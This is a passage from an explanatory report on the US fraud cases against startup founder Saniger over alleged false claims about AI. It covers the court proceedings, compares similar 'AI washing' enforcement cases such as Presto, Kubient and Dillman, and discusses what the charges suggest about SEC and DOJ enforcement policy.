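The two criminal counts each carry a maximum of 20 years in prison, for a total of 40. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York gives these maximums "for informational purposes only", and judges in fraud cases usually impose far less. The securities count also carries a fine of up to $5 million. If a jury convicts Saniger, federal law generally requires the judge to order restitution to the victims. Restitution depends on what investors lost, so he could owe far more than he personally gained.

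## The court proceedings and comparable cases

Both cases stalled for months because Saniger was in Spain. A federal court can't try a defendant who has never appeared before it, and the SEC could make little progress with its suit until it had formally served him with the complaint.

### From filing to pretrial motions

On 21 May 2025, six weeks after suing, the SEC asked the court for more time to serve Saniger abroad. The court gave it until 8 July to report on its progress. When Leiva and colleagues wrote about the cases on 10 July, the SEC had filed neither a report nor proof of service, and the criminal docket contained only the indictment.

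Spain and the United States both belong to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty under which court papers usually go through a government office in the receiving country, a process that can take months. Quinn Emanuel reported in June 2026 that the SEC had served Saniger under the treaty.

The criminal case moved sooner because Saniger, a citizen of both Spain and the United States, waived extradition. By 17 December 2025 he had pleaded not guilty and the court had released him on a $250,000 bond. According to MLex, he is allowed to live in Spain, subject to travel restrictions and other financial conditions. His waiver probably helped him get those terms, since a judge deciding on release considers whether the defendant is likely to return for trial.

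The court then scheduled an initial conference in the SEC's suit for 26 June 2026. At such a conference, a judge usually sets a timetable for exchanging documents and questioning witnesses. In the criminal case, the court made pretrial motions due in September and scheduled a status conference for 5 November. Saniger could use a pretrial motion to argue that part of the wire fraud count is too old to prosecute, or to exclude particular evidence. Most arguments about whether his statements were false would have to wait until trial, because a judge does not weigh the evidence when deciding whether to dismiss an indictment.

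Those dates come from Quinn Emanuel's alert of 11 June 2026, the latest public account of either case. As of 5 December 2026, there is no public report of what happened at the two conferences, or of a trial date, a change of plea, a settlement or any motion by Saniger.

The judge may also pause the SEC's suit until the criminal case is over. Prosecutors often want a stay because a civil defendant can question witnesses under oath before trial and get an early look at the prosecution's case. A defendant may want one too, to put off deciding whether to testify in the civil case. Judges are more willing to grant a stay once a grand jury has brought charges, as one has here. *SEC Suit Over $200M Water Machine Scheme Put On Ice* (Adlin, 2026) reports that a federal judge in New York paused another SEC fraud suit with a related criminal case in April 2026. No stay has been reported in Saniger's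 case.

Saniger can now settle with the SEC and still publicly deny wrongdoing. From 1972, the SEC barred defendants who settled from publicly denying its allegations. It dropped that policy on 18 May 2026, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A settlement with the SEC would not end the criminal prosecution.

### CETU's role

The SEC created the Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit (CETU) on 20 February 2025, about seven weeks before it sued Saniger, and put Laura D'Allaird in charge. The unit has about 30 lawyers and fraud specialists in several SEC offices. It replaced a crypto and cyber unit of about 50 people, according to Graham, Rubin and colleagues (2025) in *SEC Launches Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit Aimed at Safeguarding Investors*. In its announcement, the SEC (2025) gave the unit seven priorities, starting with fraud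 committed using new technologies such as AI. The others include crypto fraud, hacking for inside information and takeovers of customers' brokerage accounts.

There is no public evidence that CETU worked on the Saniger case, although it looks like an obvious one for the unit. The SEC does not mention CETU in its release. The SEC ran the investigation from San Francisco, but CETU could still have been involved because its staff work from several offices.

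The SEC's suit against Ramil Palafox, filed the same month on 22 April 2025, is more informative. His company, PGI Global, had raised about $198 million for supposed crypto and currency trading. In its announcement, the SEC (2025) quotes D'Allaird and names her as one of the investigation's two supervisors. It would probably have credited her new unit, CETU, in the Saniger case too if the unit had played a significant part. The Saniger investigation was also well advanced when CETU was created, since Saniger agreed in the month of its creation to pause the deadline for the SEC's suit.

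Jason Burt, the deputy enforcement director who oversaw CETU and four other specialized units, was leaving the SEC in spring 2026, according to *Latest Leadership Change in the Division of Enforcement* (2026).

### How comparable cases ended

The government has punished false claims about software with anything from a cease-and-desist order to prison. The table shows five cases. The details of the first two and of the Kubient case come from Quinn Emanuel.

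| Defendant | What investors or clients heard | What the authorities found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | It used AI to predict which companies were "about to make it big" | It lacked the AI capabilities it advertised | Settled in March 2024 for $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It lacked the AI capabilities it advertised | Settled in March 2024 for $175,000 |
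| Presto Automation | Its drive-through system eliminated human order taking | Workers abroad entered the vast majority of orders on Presto's own version | Settled in January 2025 with no penalty |
| Former chief executive of Kubient | Its AI prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products | The company had analyzed "no actual data" to support the claims | Pleaded guilty; a year and a day in prison |
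| Japheth Dillman, founder of Block Bits | Its automated trading software was finished and working | The software did not work | Convicted in August 2026; sentencing due on 8 December |

The SEC charged Delphia and Global Predictions under the law governing investment advisers, and also faulted them for lacking procedures to catch such misstatements. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. Their cases are weak comparisons for Saniger's because he was selling shares in his own company and faces prison.

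Presto's product, Presto Voice, was much more like Nate's. It took drive-through orders at fast-food restaurants. In the first version built on Presto's own technology, software transcribed the customer's speech for a worker, usually in the Philippines or India, who entered the order. The system then read a confirmation back to the customer. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that this version needed a worker for every order. A later version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed one about 70% of the time.

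Presto nevertheless told investors that the system had "non-intervention" rates above 95%. It counted orders completed without help from restaurant staff, ignoring help from workers abroad. In January 2023 one executive warned colleagues that Presto was reporting this accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Saniger could similarly argue that "success" in his February 2020 email meant any completed order, but the SEC treated Presto's figures as misleading even though they were accurate under the company's own definition. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, however, so no court ruled on whether the SEC was right.

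Presto's punishment was far lighter than what Saniger faces. It agreed to a cease-and-desist order, and The D&O Diary notes that the SEC imposed no civil penalty. The SEC charged only the company, and it brought the false-statement charge under Section 17(a)(2), which requires only negligence. Presto had also disclosed its use of workers in detail in late 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation, whereas Saniger allegedly kept misleading investors after The Information's article. Presto's finances may also have mattered, since Nasdaq had delisted its shares by then, but this is a guess.

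The Kubient case shows that a false claim about AI can contribute to a prison sentence. Kubient was an advertising technology company whose flagship product, KAI, was supposed to detect ads being viewed by software rather than people. The SEC alleged that its chief executive fabricated results for KAI and that the company used them when it sold shares to the public. He pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case. Because prosecutors described his crime as an accounting fraud scheme, his sentence is a poor guide to what a judge would impose for claims about AI alone.

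Dillman's case is the closest recent example of a jury deciding whether a founder lied about having working software. He told investors that Block Bits would make money with the "Autotrader", a cryptocurrency trading program that he said was complete. According to the IRS's *Founder of cryptocurrency trading fund convicted of defrauding investors* (2026), he knew it did not work. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of wire fraud and conspiracy after a 10-day trial.

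More than 20 investors lost nearly $1 million, a much smaller amount than in Saniger's case. But the evidence against Dillman was in some ways stronger. He and a partner used investors' money to pay themselves and to make risky investments, then told investors that losing trades had made a profit. His co-founder also testified against him under a plea agreement, Law360 reported. The government does not accuse Saniger of diverting the money Nate raised, and there are no public reports that a former colleague has agreed to testify against him.

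Quinn Emanuel called Saniger's case the first over AI disclosures to proceed toward trial. A jury has already returned a verdict in Dillman's case, but the IRS describes the Autotrader as an automated algorithm rather than as AI, so Quinn Emanuel's claim can still be true. The difference may not matter much to a jury, because in both cases the founder allegedly said that a program worked when he knew it did not.

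Older technology cases raise the same issue. In 2018 the SEC accused Elizabeth Holmes of raising more than $700 million for Theranos by claiming that its own device could run many kinds of blood test. The company actually ran most of them on modified commercial machines. Like the shoppers and investors who tried Nate's app, people who received a Theranos result could not tell how the company had produced it. Holmes settled the SEC's case by agreeing to pay a $500,000 penalty, return 18.9 million shares and accept a ten-year ban on running public companies. In a separate criminal case, a jury convicted her in 2022 of defrauding investors.

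### What the case shows about enforcement policy

Lawyers soon disagreed about what the charges against Saniger showed about the Trump administration. On 17 April 2025, the law firm Debevoise argued in *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) that the SEC and the Department of Justice would keep bringing such cases, including over private fundraising. The D&O Diary (2025) called the alleged scheme "a garden-variety fraud" that would have attracted prosecutors whether or not it involved AI, and warned against treating the charges as a guide to AI policy.

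Although their conclusions differ, both say that most of the investigation took place before Trump returned to office in January 2025. Debevoise adds that this history and the brazenness of the alleged fraud may give the case "only limited predictive value" for less clear-cut ones. The SEC was also nearing its deadline for seeking penalties, which weakens the idea that the filing date reflected a new policy.

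The new leadership could still have dropped the case. According to Gibson Dunn, the SEC closed 1,095 matters without bringing charges in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. It has also abandoned inherited lawsuits, including a 2024 fraud suit against the founder of a crypto social media platform. But it sued Saniger and then served him in Spain. This is some evidence for Debevoise's view, but it may only show that the SEC thought it had a strong fraud case.

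Officials linked the case to AI policy. Matthew Podolsky, then the acting US Attorney in Manhattan, said that deception like Saniger's diverts money from legitimate startups and slows the development of AI. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, he promised that it would keep pursuing people who harm investors "by touting false innovation". The law firm Weil's *Recent SEC and DOJ Enforcement Actions and Charges* (2025) connects such statements to Trump's January 2025 order on American dominance in AI. On this view, the administration has a reason to punish founders who fake AI because it wants investors to fund the technology.

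But the same prosecutors were already bringing similar cases under Biden. In November 2024 they charged Joanna Smith-Griffin, who ran another AI startup, with defrauding investors, according to the Justice Department's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024). The SEC settled with Presto six days before Trump's inauguration. In *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025), the law firm Ropes & Gray saw no sign that the agency's new leaders would change course.

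In March 2025, less than two weeks before prosecutors announced the charges against Saniger, President Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the electric truck maker Nikola. The SEC had accused Milton of misleading investors about the company's technology, including with a video of a truck that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill.

The SEC's record since then fits The D&O Diary's reading better. Gibson Dunn counts 456 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025, reportedly the lowest total in about 20 years. The agency announced 122 in the first half of 2026, down from 146 in the same period of 2025. Its enforcement division had three leaders in a year, all of whom emphasized a return to basic fraud cases. Their shared priorities were offering fraud, accounting fraud, insider trading, market manipulation and misconduct by investment advisers, with no separate mention of AI washing.

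Saniger's case fits those priorities anyway, because it alleges fraud in selling shares and targets an individual. About two-thirds of the SEC's standalone cases in fiscal 2025 named at least one individual. The agency might be less interested in bringing a case like Presto's now. It accused Presto of negligent misstatements and weak disclosure controls, and its recent enforcement chiefs have treated violations that don't involve fraud as less serious.

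The SEC has continued to sue people who attract investors with claims about AI, but in several of these cases the alleged fraud went well beyond exaggerating a product. The SEC mainly alleges that Palafox misappropriated more than $57 million and used most of the remaining money to pay earlier investors, though Weil treats the case as AI washing because he claimed to have an AI trading platform. In May 2026 the agency sued a Texas man who had raised about $12.3 million partly by promising to use AI trading bots. It accused him of misappropriating at least $6.2 million and inventing account statements. In October it alleged that two more schemes involving AI trading bots had taken at least $15.3 million from ordinary investors, according to IBTimes UK's *Fake SEC Credentials and AI Trading Bots Allegedly Tricked Investors* (2026).

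Saniger ran a real company that employed engineers and data scientists, and he sold its shares to professional funds. The 2026 cases are therefore of little help in predicting how the SEC would treat a similar founder who exaggerated less.

Criminal cases involving AI companies also vary. In April 2026, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged officers of a company that said it sold AI-driven business automation, but the alleged lies concerned its finances. In November, Saniger's prosecutors announced charges against three foreign nationals over an alleged plan to use "super intelligence" to defraud companies of $129 million, according to the Justice Department's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). In that case, AI was allegedly a tool for the fraud rather than the subject of the lies.
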